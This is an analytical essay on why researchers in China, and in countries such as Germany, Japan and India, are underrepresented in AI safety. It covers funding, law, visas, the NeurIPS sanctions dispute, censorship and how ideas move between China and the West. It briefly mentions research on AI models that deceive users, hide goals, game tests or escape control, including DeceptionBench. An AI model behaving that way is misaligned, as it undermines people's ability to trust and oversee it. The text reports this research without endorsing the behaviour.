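| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 141 |
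| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 13 at most |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | none |
| Japan | 931 | 99 at most | none |
| Singapore | 931 at most | 165 | none |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 10 |

The figure for Germany is a maximum because the count of 13 people covers all of continental Europe. Gaps in the headcount, especially in universities, also affect this figure.

The language explanation does not fit India well. Its researchers study and write in English, but it has no listed technical organisation, and safety makes up a smaller share of its AI articles than of China's. But Indian safety research is also very new, so organisations may not have had time to form. If growth was steady, India published about 65 safety articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024, when Germany published about 640 and Britain about 590. India also has few of the researchers whom selective programmes tend to choose. Only 4 per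 cent of its safety articles are highly cited, compared with 14 per cent of American ones, and only 28 first authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in India.

Difficulty writing about safety in English doesn't explain why the organisations are in London rather than Berlin or Munich. Germany publishes more safety articles than Britain, and safety is a larger part of its AI research, so German researchers evidently cope with the language. Yet Britain has 5.7 listed staff for every 100 articles, compared with at most 0.5 in Germany.

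Japan is the best case for language as an explanation. It is rich, its citizens can make short trips to the United States and Britain without a visa, and foreign foundations can fund work there fairly easily. Yet safety accounts for only 1.6 per cent of its AI articles, about the same as in China. Germans tend to speak better English than Japanese people do, which might explain why Germany and Japan differ so much though neither is an English-speaking country. But Japan is not especially strong in machine learning either, and it apparently had fewer first authors at NeurIPS 2025 than Switzerland. So part of its absence from safety networks reflects its position in machine learning generally.

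Singapore does best for its size. It is outside ETO's top ten countries by number of safety articles, so it has at most 931, and at least 18 per cent of them are highly cited. It also has a shared office, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which speakers at the Tsinghua launch mentioned along with Constellation and LISA. Singapore's record fits the language explanation, but the country also has money, strong universities and an easy visa system, and we can't tell from one country which of these mattered.

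The pattern in AI ethics fits the language explanation a little better. India and Britain each have a larger share of papers on AI bias than of NeurIPS papers, while China has a much smaller one. But Germany, Italy and Spain each publish hundreds of English-language journal articles on AI ethics.

### Recruitment by word of mouth

Recruitment differs between AI safety and machine learning. Many of the people who built the AI safety field met through effective altruism or through the rationalists, a community around LessWrong that tries to reason more carefully. A student in Oxford or Berkeley might join a local group, read what its members recommended, meet someone from a safety organisation and hear about an unadvertised job. Machine learning also has networks of supervisors and friends, but universities everywhere teach it, and its large conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. A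 newcomer in Wuhan can therefore get a paper into NeurIPS without knowing anyone there, but would have found it much harder to get a safety job in Berkeley without contacts.

Effective altruism may also have put people in China off AI safety. *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a post from May 2023, calls the movement a "toxic brand" there and says that the idea of altruism makes people suspicious. It recommends keeping AI safety separate from effective altruism and paying researchers well enough that they tell their friends. alkjash describes a widespread assumption in China that other people are out to get you, but left the country at age four, relies mostly on older relatives and popular culture, and suspects that younger people partly reject such attitudes. These are opinions, and nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese machine learning researchers about this.

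If effective altruism were the main route into AI safety, countries with more effective altruists should have more safety staff. Germany had 7.0 per cent of the respondents to the movement's 2024 survey, and Britain had 13.5 per cent. Britain has 141 technical staff, so at the same ratio of staff to respondents Germany would have about 73, at least five times as many as it does. Part of the shortfall may be Germans who moved to London, since about a third of the respondents in Britain had come from another country. In that case, the movement recruits people in many places, and they then move to the hubs.

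China's own safety field grew differently, starting with established scientists who could bring students and colleagues with them, as Singer and colleagues describe. Effective altruism is an even worse explanation for the scarcity of Chinese authors in AI ethics, because that field never recruited through the movement and Chinese authors seem to be even scarcer there.

Programmes such as MATS, Pivotal and GovAI's fellowships have since made it possible to apply without an introduction. This must have helped people who knew nobody in the field, but it is unclear how much it changed who gets in. GovAI gets thousands of applications for every hundred or so it can accept, so small advantages matter. Someone who already knows the literature and has a reference from a person the selectors trust will probably do better than an equally able stranger. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of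 the countries that applicants and fellows came from before and after the programmes expanded, which would help show how much the intake changed.

A newcomer in China also has fewer places to go between reading about AI safety and working on it. *Dorms for AI Safety*, by a writer who lives in both London and Beijing, lists Concordia AI and two newer groups but says they don't draw people the way London and San Francisco do. The new hub at Tsinghua could change this if it attracts people from outside the university.

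A large majority of recent conference papers on safety have no confirmed link to the established network, which is the strongest sign that the field has opened up. But publishing on safety doesn't necessarily bring a researcher into that network, since someone can publish on jailbreaks for years without visiting Constellation.

### Private money

Labenz argues in Cognitive Revolution that Western AI safety owes its existence to private donors, because an American with an odd idea needs to convince only one wealthy patron and doesn't need the government's permission. Machine learning depended much less on such donors, because companies could sell the results and science agencies already paid for computer science. A country without donors willing to fund odd ideas can therefore become very good at machine learning and still have nothing like the small institutes that started AI safety in Berkeley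 and Oxford.

Nick Corvino made a similar argument about China in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, Corvino thinks independent safety researchers there have "basically no money". They have few donors, and there are few full-time jobs outside established institutions, so people who want to work on safety have to join a university, a government-backed laboratory or a company. Commercial safety firms are another option, but they can do only what customers will pay for, which is probably tests that help a company launch a product rather than research on problems that may be ten years away.

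Corvino attributes part of this to the short history of Chinese charity. The modern sector expanded after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and the first Charity Law dates from 2016. Labenz also had the impression that most Chinese nonprofits provide services that address obvious social problems, and that donors prefer causes everyone can agree on.

China does not lack charitable donations in general. *Giving China 2024*, a report by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the firm Yishan Data, estimates that charities received money and goods worth 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2023, 77 per cent of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, and a thousandth of that, about $2 million, would pay for a small safety institute. The figures suggest that Chinese donors could afford to support AI safety if they wanted to, but they don't show how much went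 to the field, so they can't confirm that the answer is "basically" nothing.

### Chinese nonprofit law

China's Overseas NGO Law makes it hard for foreign donors to take their place. A foreign nonprofit can register a representative office in China or file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary activity has to pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. Without registering or filing, a nonprofit may not carry out activities in China or pay anyone else to do so on its behalf.

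A foundation in San Francisco that wanted to support two young researchers for a year could give them a grant directly if they lived in Berkeley. If they lived in Chengdu, the law would first require it to have an office there or a willing partner, most likely a university. A university willing to take on the paperwork could probably employ the researchers itself, so the law makes it easier to fund people who already have an institution's support.

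The law is much less of an obstacle to ordinary machine learning research, which makes it one of the few laws that treat the two fields differently. Article 53 leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between their scientific institutes, to other regulations. So a joint project between professors at Tsinghua and Stanford doesn't have to follow the route for foreign charities, though it may meet other political obstacles.

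Even a legal grant from California could do the field more harm than good if the Chinese government came to see safety groups as tools of foreign influence. Chinese donors have a reason to be careful too. Since an amendment in 2023, Article 4 of the Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. That doesn't forbid research on AI risk, but a cautious foundation may prefer to fund scholarships or hospitals rather than anything that might look political.

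The effect on AI ethics could be larger, because much Western work in the field consists of public criticism. Lawfare contrasts the United States, where courts, journalists, campaigners and local communities all influence AI policy, with China, where experts and citizens may comment within limits but don't form independent sources of political pressure. It is hard to imagine a foundation-funded Chinese equivalent of the AI Now Institute attacking government policy. But this can't be the whole explanation either. Developing general methods for measuring and reducing bias doesn't require a campaigning organisation, yet China has only 1 per cent of the first authors in that area.

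### What money does not explain

The money explanation only partly fits other countries. India also restricts foreign donations, which nonprofits can accept only with government registration or permission, so its lack of safety organisations could have the same cause as China's. But Germany and Japan have plenty of rich people and no comparable obstacle, and neither has produced many safety organisations. Donors' interest in AI safety is evidently as important as laws that let them fund it, and most interested donors live near the existing hubs or know people there.

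Chinese universities have also published more and more papers on frontier safety despite a lack of philanthropy. Labenz thinks they took up AI safety faster than American universities did. ETO's data don't support that for safety in the broad sense, but he was talking mainly about risks from the most advanced systems.

Money thus explains well why China has so few independent safety organisations, but it does not explain well why safety's share of AI research is a third as large in China as in the United States. Chinese professors have salaries, students and computers, so they could do more safety research without foundation grants.

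### Visas and time abroad

A visa refusal does more damage to a career in AI safety than to one in machine learning. A machine learning conference lasts about a week. If the first author can't get a visa, a colleague can often present the paper, which still counts as a publication. Safety fellowships last for months, mostly in Berkeley or London, and someone who can't get there may lose the mentor, the workspace and the contacts that lead to a job.

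American policy makes this harder for some Chinese applicants. In 2020 the US government began denying visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it believes support China's military. The rule also applies to machine learning, but China still overtook the United States at NeurIPS because researchers can do the work at home. Such rules could do more harm to a field that trains people by bringing them to two cities.

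Visas could also deter Chinese-born researchers already working in the Bay Area from joining safety organisations, because a person whose right to stay depends on an employer might hesitate to leave Google for a small nonprofit. The missing count of Chinese-born staff at the area's safety organisations would be especially useful, because it would separate problems of location from problems of recruitment.

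In 2022, the AI ethics conference FAccT met in Seoul, a short flight from Beijing, but China's pandemic rules still made foreign travel very difficult that summer. Low attendance from China would therefore show little about the effect of visas or distance.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

The clearest recent case of a formal barrier came from NeurIPS, machine learning's largest conference, which added a sanctions clause to its handbook for authors on 23 March 2026. As *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) recounts, the conference said in the clause that American law required it to reject submissions from sanctioned institutions. The clause linked to a page of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. But according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, that page covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had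 to follow.

Reports differ on whom the clause excluded. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) describes a ban on organisations on the Treasury's strictest list, the Specially Designated Nationals. The two accounts don't fit together well, because in 2021 the Treasury put Huawei and SMIC on a separate list, which restricts Americans from investing in them but doesn't ban other dealings. The Transmitter's account of a link to all the Treasury's restrictions best explains the discrepancy. Those restrictions include the two companies, although the law didn't oblige NeurIPS to turn away their papers.

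Chinese organisations reacted within days. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, called for a boycott unless NeurIPS changed the rule. On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential body with government ties, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that CAST stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend NeurIPS and planned to spend the money on other conferences in China and abroad. It would also no longer count papers from NeurIPS 2026 when evaluating researchers for funding. At least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to serve as area chairs, who oversee reviewers.

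The NeurIPS organisers backed down within four days. They apologised, reworded the clause and linked instead to a narrower list of sanctioned people and companies. They said the policy now matched those of earlier years and of other international conferences. Institutions on the narrower list still can't submit papers. When the organisers made the change, it was unclear whether CAST would restore the funding or count the papers after all.

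This dispute can't explain why Chinese researchers are scarce in AI safety, because they were scarce long before 2026. If it kept some Chinese researchers away from NeurIPS, China's share of machine learning papers would fall towards its share of safety papers. Some Chinese safety papers would disappear too, because the same conferences publish them.

It does show that a country has more leverage in a dispute over access when more of the participants work there. More than a third of the first authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China, so a boycott would have badly damaged the conference. The safety fellowships and shared offices in Berkeley and London have few participants from China. If one of them adopted an overly strict rule by mistake, CAST would have little to threaten it with, and the rule might last much longer than four days.

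## Ideas of risk, politics and careers as explanations

A professor at Tsinghua with a salary, students and no need for a visa can still decide against working on AI safety. The professor may think that superintelligence is a long way off, that the topic could cause political trouble, or that it won't lead to promotion. Such reasons probably explain why few Chinese researchers join independent safety organisations or criticise AI policy in public, but they explain less well why safety makes up so little of China's AI research.

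### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking researchers usually talk about safety when a system might do harm by itself, and about security when somebody might attack it. A Chinese laboratory that works on AI *anquan* may be studying either, protecting personal data, or filtering forbidden content.

Content is a large part of what "safety" means for AI in China. Wang (2026) explains in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that Chinese law requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". According to China Media Project (2025), Chinese "safety" standards include tests for those values, and ten of the 17 companies that signed China's AI safety commitments contributed to the standards.

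Official documents can be just as hard to interpret. China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI *anquan* incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, but the term could refer to a model that escapes control or to a cyberattack on a power station. Context sometimes helps, as in July 2024, when the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* in a passage about public safety. An expert told China Media Project that this was the first time such a senior document had referred directly to AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content.

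*Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", which could distort paper counts in either direction. A search for safety papers may miss relevant work if Chinese authors translate the word as "security", and may pick up ordinary research on data protection if they translate it as "safety". The double meaning is unlikely to explain why China has so little safety research for its size. German *Sicherheit* has the same two meanings, and safety's share of AI articles is more than twice as high in Germany as in China.

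### Control and speed

Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans and Chinese are having different debates about AI. Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition. In Lee's account, Americans weigh safety against speed, asking how quickly companies should build more capable models, given how well anyone can test and secure them, and worrying about what the model itself might do. Chinese officials are concerned with speed and control. They want AI to spread quickly through the economy but worry that it will weaken the Party's hold on information, data and social order.

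Lee roughly matches the aim of control to the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees content rules and the labelling of synthetic media, and the aim of speed to the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission. The latter two help carry out the "AI+" plan, which aims for AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The two sides overlap, since the industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules and the CAC supervises the committee behind China's AI safety framework.

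A researcher who studies whether models hide their goals isn't an obvious ally for either side. Lee thinks the people who work on frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Companies have similar priorities, because a chatbot that gives the wrong answer about Tiananmen can endanger the business now, while regulators may never notice a hidden tendency to deceive people. A Chinese company with ten safety staff would have good reason to assign most of them to content.

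Lee's main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, but not slowing down. But political security is Chen's job, and a science minister might have ordered the six risks differently. Kyle Chan offers some independent support in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), where he writes that Chinese policymakers until recently concentrated on political and social risks such as deepfakes and took large-scale dangers less seriously.

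The emphasis on speed could also help explain why safety is such a small share of Chinese AI research. Matt Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi Jinping thinks AI can improve a huge number of industries. A country that pays researchers to apply AI to factories and power grids will publish many papers unrelated to safety. These papers lower safety's share of the total even if Chinese researchers care about safety as much as anyone else.

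Lee's argument fits AI ethics too, since officials who want control have little use for the outside criticism that fills many FAccT papers.

### Belief in superintelligence

Many people in China find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and "distinctly Western", according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The article imagines that officials in Beijing might respond to a rogue system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable. Safety researchers would object that pulling the plug works only if people notice the problem in time and know where the system is running, and that nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model.

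Thompson's interviewees suggest reasons for the difference. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, thinks that many people who build AI in the West grew up on science fiction about life after human-level AI (AGI), though he calls this "sort of a hot take". Sheehan thinks Americans treat each new result or accident as a clue to whether AGI is near, while Chinese leaders do not interpret the same events this way. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. People who expect this have less reason to fear a sudden loss of control than people who expect software to improve itself within months.

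These generalisations have exceptions. Huang Tiejun, now chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about very advanced AI as early as 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that he is devoted to building AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

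Official statements vary as much as the researchers' views:

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank | People could lose control of AI, but this is a medium-to-low priority |
| September 2026 | CAC, in its latest governance framework | Risks include loss of control and AI-related biological threats |
| September 2026 | Chen Yixin, Minister of State Security | Six kinds of risk, with political security first |
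| September 2026 | Xi Jinping, on a visit to Washington | AI must stay under human control |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival |

CAICT's rating may already be out of date, since CAICT added loss of control to its safety tests in February 2026. Xi's remark is ambiguous, and Lee asks whether he meant humanity's control or the Party's.

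The article in *Qiushi* is the strongest evidence that senior people take extreme risks seriously. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan knows of no stronger language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article discusses an "intelligence explosion", though the Chinese term (智能爆发) can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. It does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

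Beliefs about superintelligence should affect research on some topics much more than others. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is a century away has little reason to study how an AI might escape, but still has good reasons to study jailbreaks, bias and unreliable image classifiers. ETO's broad definition of safety consists largely of such everyday subjects, yet by that definition safety's share of AI articles is a third as large in China as in the United States. Disbelief in superintelligence therefore can't account for most of the gap. It might explain a gap in work on loss of control, but the narrower counts don't compare the two countries.

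This explanation fits AI ethics even worse. Someone who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction could be more interested in unfair loan decisions, so the explanation wrongly predicts that China would be strong at FAccT.

### What people may say

China's censors allow a good deal of talk about human extinction. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an AI Frontiers article by a GovAI fellow, analysed more than 60 pieces in the mainland Chinese media about four Western essays on advanced AI. The pieces tended to be urgent, credible summaries, though they often left out US-China rivalry or the Party's control over AI. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translated a September 2026 report in which the state-run Global Times passed on a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

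The Chinese press has even published calls to slow down. In October 2026 the Shanghai news site The Paper interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a French AI policy specialist, and a Communist Youth League newspaper republished the interview online. Miailhe put the chance of catastrophe at one in five, citing leading AI scientists, and said that the United States and China must agree on limits so that the race can slow (张, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*). But he is a foreigner, he asked the same of both countries, and he praised China's approach to AI governance. A Chinese professor who told Beijing to slow down on its own would take a much greater risk.

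In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition on the Beijing subway, and she later warned that a national online identity system would give the state more control over people's lives. According to Wang, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have also removed milder pieces, including some that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools and others that warned creative work would get worse. Criticism is safer when it is presented as help with responsible government. Wang gives the example of a widely discussed case in which a court ruled against a company for firing a worker whose job AI had taken over.

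Self-censorship is harder to observe. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer whose blog post went viral, compared two futures, one communist and one in which a few companies own everything. In Zhang's translation, Liu stops describing the communist future for fear that the description wouldn't get past the censors. This is only one post, but the part that made Liu nervous was about politics, not dangerous AI.

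Political limits on speech probably harm AI ethics more than AI safety. Facial recognition, police use of algorithms and discrimination against minorities are central subjects at FAccT, and in China they lead quickly to criticism of the state, while interpretability research does not. Politics could also explain why Chinese safety researchers rarely campaign. But censorship can't be the main reason Japan and India have similarly small shares of safety research, because debate is much freer there.

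People may also stay silent about AI's risks without believing that they are small. In a KPMG survey, 69 per cent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Wang warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because people there form their opinions from news that the state has filtered.

### Suspicion on both sides

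In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI, which he said would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Lee reports. Experts quoted in the Global Times saw little difference between Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who didn't, because they thought both groups wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). An analyst at the research firm Omdia gave a more practical explanation in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), saying that Beijing regards AI as essential to its sovereignty and won't accept a pause that American companies have designed.

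The suspicion has some basis in what Americans say. Wang points to Anthropic's warning that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. Thompson often hears people who worry about AI safety reason that America must slow down, it can't unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. Labenz calls the short version "but China" and estimates in Cognitive Revolution that it ends about half of all American arguments about AI policy. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that China itself is often presented as the safety threat. A student in Wuhan who reads this literature will soon find their own country among the dangers. That could put people off joining Western safety organisations, though the only evidence so far is remarks like Liu's about not trusting Anthropic.

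Suspicion of Western motives needn't put Chinese researchers off AI safety. Chan draws a parallel with climate change, which some Chinese commentators once called a Western conspiracy to hold China back. In 2006, after four years of study, twelve government agencies reported that climate change already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply. A year later, President Hu Jintao still insisted that rich countries should cut emissions first. So Chinese scientists studied the problem seriously while their government resisted foreign demands, and the same could happen with AI. The parallel isn't exact, because clean technology also gave China energy security and new industries, while AI safety has no comparable commercial reward yet.

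Members of LessWrong have been debating how to reach a Chinese audience. A post by jacquesthibs follows up on *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*. Another post, *Please Give Them a Chance*, discusses China, rationalism and AI safety. alkjash welcomes it as a step towards greater awareness and, eventually, an international pause, but also expects trouble, partly because of the role of shame in Chinese society and partly because many Chinese people believe the world still looks down on them after a "century of humiliation". The post is accurately labelled "intuitions and anecdotes".

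If alkjash is right about national pride, volunteers who present translated safety essays as preparation for a pause will probably confirm the suspicion that safety is a means of holding China back. Chinese journalists are already summarising the essays anyway. Chan advises presenting AI safety as something China needs for itself, and the climate history partly supports this advice.

### What universities and companies reward

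A young academic in China has strong reasons to write conference papers, because promotion often depends on them. An essay on the Alignment Forum doesn't count towards promotion, even if many people in Berkeley admire it, so there is little reason to write one. Leaving a university to start a small institute would be riskier still.

American universities also reward papers over forum posts, but an American who writes essays instead of papers can seek funding from nonprofits and private donors. The career explanation therefore depends on China's shortage of private money. It explains the missing essays and institutes well, but it is weaker at explaining any shortage of safety papers, because a safety paper at ICML ought to help a Chinese academic's career about as much as any other ICML paper.

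That was less true when reviewers rarely saw safety papers. A supervisor in 2019 could reasonably have advised a student against working on safety, but might recommend it now. If careers are the main explanation, China's share of conference papers on safety should be rising towards its share of all conference papers.

Publication patterns in AI ethics offer some support for this explanation. Chinese researchers write many papers on responsible AI at the large general conferences but hardly any on general fairness, a subject closely tied to FAccT. We would expect this if universities gave more credit for NeurIPS papers than for FAccT papers. Differences in subject could produce the same pattern, so checking some universities' promotion rules would help.

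Companies have their own reason to leave safety research to others. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can use the results as American companies solve the hard problems of alignment and security. This makes commercial sense as long as the Americans publish their methods and the methods work on Chinese models. The approach may already be changing. By December 2026, Thorbecke thought China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

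### The rise after 2023

Chinese researchers now write nearly four times as many frontier safety papers a month as they did in 2023–24. Chinese culture, the word *anquan* and the Party's hold on public debate did not change much in that time, so none of them can have been a fixed barrier to this kind of research.

It is harder to identify what did change, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits the timing of the growth in Chinese safety research better than official approval does. ETO's data show an especially big jump in Chinese safety articles in 2023, and most of that work must have started before China signed the Bletchley declaration that November. Official approval must still have made the subject safer for academics. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reports that AI safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied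 to technological progress and competition with other countries.

The number of safety papers from all countries at the three main machine learning conferences has also nearly tripled since 2024, so the rise was not limited to China. Chinese researchers may have responded to better chatbots at the same time as everyone else. In that case, politics and careers determined how easily they could respond but didn't start the growth.

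### Chinese-born researchers in the West

Researchers who grew up in China and now work in California help separate some of these explanations. Chinese promotion rules no longer affect them, and censorship affects them only indirectly, for instance if they worry about relatives at home. If those pressures are the main cause of the scarcity, Chinese-born researchers should be about as common in American safety teams as in American machine learning generally.

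Between 35 and 40 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China. If the same share held among the 270 technical safety staff whom McAleese's list places in the Bay Area, roughly 95 to 110 of them would have one. If the true number were close to 100, conditions inside China would look like the main obstacle. If it were 20, the cause would have to be something that also applies in California, such as beliefs people brought with them, recruitment through friends, insecure visas or dislike of the field's language about China.

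A comparison within one company would narrow this down further. Google DeepMind's safety researchers and its other researchers have the same employer and presumably get much the same help with visas. Conference papers list all their authors, so in a few weeks someone could look up the first degrees of people on the company's safety papers and on a random sample of its other papers. Google's many fairness papers would allow the same comparison for AI ethics.

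## Whose questions get studied

Many researchers in China work on the problems that people in Berkeley and London care about most, even if few of them work in offices there. Chinese papers on frontier safety now closely resemble Western ones. Chinese technology media summarise Western essays for large audiences, but much less seems to go from China to the West. Methods for measuring fairness and testing chatbots have also spread from English-speaking countries, sometimes to places where they fit badly.

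### Western problems in Chinese papers

Nearly every Chinese paper that Labenz picked for his episode of Cognitive Revolution has a Western counterpart. *DeceptionBench*, for example, resembles Apollo Research's work on models that deceive people. Labenz called a Chinese paper on the gap between a model's behaviour and its internal workings "a total LessWrong cultural victory".

The pair that most surprised Labenz is about removing dangerous knowledge. At an event around WAIC in July 2026, he saw a talk on mixture-of-experts models, which divide their work among many smaller networks called experts. The talk described confining hazardous abilities to particular experts so that an operator could switch those off. That same month, AE Studio and Anthropic published GRAM, a method with much the same aim. Labenz's show notes describe the two as independent, but GRAM builds on a 2024 paper that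 the speaker may also have read. Labenz found no written version of the talk, so nobody can check what it cites.

Chinese officials also read foreign work. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, covers a 2025 CAICT report on AI governance whose four authors include people from the industry and public security ministries. The report cites a German study of jailbreaks, Stanford's AI Index and an international list of common weaknesses in language models. Tencent's research institute has also used that list.

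### Four essays in the Chinese media

Calvin Duff, the GovAI fellow who wrote the study in AI Frontiers, collected 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays. He looked at whether each piece took a position on the essay, whether it mentioned US-China competition, and how many views it had.

| Essay | Subject | Chinese pieces | Duff's estimate of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | An American "Manhattan Project" for AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
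| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | How countries might deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A race between the United States and China | Over 20 | Over a million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | Over a million |

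About 85 per cent of the pieces took no position. Only 43 per cent mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Duff thinks writers and editors mostly made these cuts themselves, because the originals are freely available in China and some pieces discussed China openly. Their readers may also care more about technology than about geopolitics.

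Many Chinese readers have therefore encountered the argument that people could lose control of AI without the argument that China must not develop advanced AI first. That probably makes the first argument easier to accept.

Duff searched only for coverage of Western essays, so his study can't show how much of the Chinese debate starts from Western writing. View counts also only roughly measure readership, since one person may open several pieces and finish none. He suggests the coverage could influence policy, because Sheehan has described how Chinese academics and journalists bring foreign debates into rulemaking. But he doesn't trace any regulation or research project back to one of the four essays.

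### Chinese work read abroad

Nobody seems to have done the same study in reverse, with Chinese essays and the Western media. English speakers who want to follow the Chinese debate rely heavily on a few translators and on newsletters such as Concordia AI's. Labenz described the Chinese company whose AI agent reports daily on American safety debates, and said he knew of little like it in the other direction.

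Chinese safety articles are about as likely as American ones to be highly cited, but ETO's figures don't show how many of the citations come from abroad.

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, report that researchers working in many languages have widely adopted the categories and methods of SALAD-Bench, a Chinese safety test from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yet the test is entirely in English. Mustafa and Wu scored 37 tests on how well they represent different languages and cultures, and SALAD-Bench came last, with 3 points out of 18 and none for locally relevant harms.

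By contrast, ChinAI reports that Flames is in Chinese. The laboratory built it with Fudan University to test values such as harmony. A laboratory that wants foreigners to use its tests has a good reason to write them in English and use categories foreigners already know.

### What Chinese and foreign tests look for

CAICT compared Chinese safety tests with foreign ones in a November 2025 report. According to the summary in *AI Safety in China #24*, both use similar methods, but foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate more on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

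The subjects overlap as well, most clearly in cybersecurity. CAICT assessed 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one part of the assessment, people without expertise obtained working attack code in about a third of their attempts. British and American evaluators would find both the concern and the method familiar.

The difference is clearer in how people examine a model's written reasoning. Safety researchers in Berkeley and London read it for signs that a model is deceiving its users or gaming a test. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of it involved sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk" (ChinAI, 2026).

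CAICT's attention to content fits the priorities of Chinese regulators, who, Graylin and colleagues report, still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. But CAICT's first tests, in April 2024, also checked models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, and it has since added tests for loss of control.

Companies differ in a similar way. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares 44 documents from the two countries. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the comparison found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks. Chinese laboratories acknowledge this practice but have not adopted it systematically.

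The language of policy documents shows the same contrast. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) measures which words appear near "safety" in texts from 2023 to 2025. On its scale, 0 means two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always occur together. In American texts, the words most strongly associated with "safety" are robustness (0.38) and reliability (0.34). In European texts, they are health (0.52) and security (0.32). In Chinese texts, the words most strongly associated with *anquan* ("safety") are stability (0.24) and testing (0.23). The Chinese scores are lower, as expected for a word with so many uses.

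### Caste and American fairness methods

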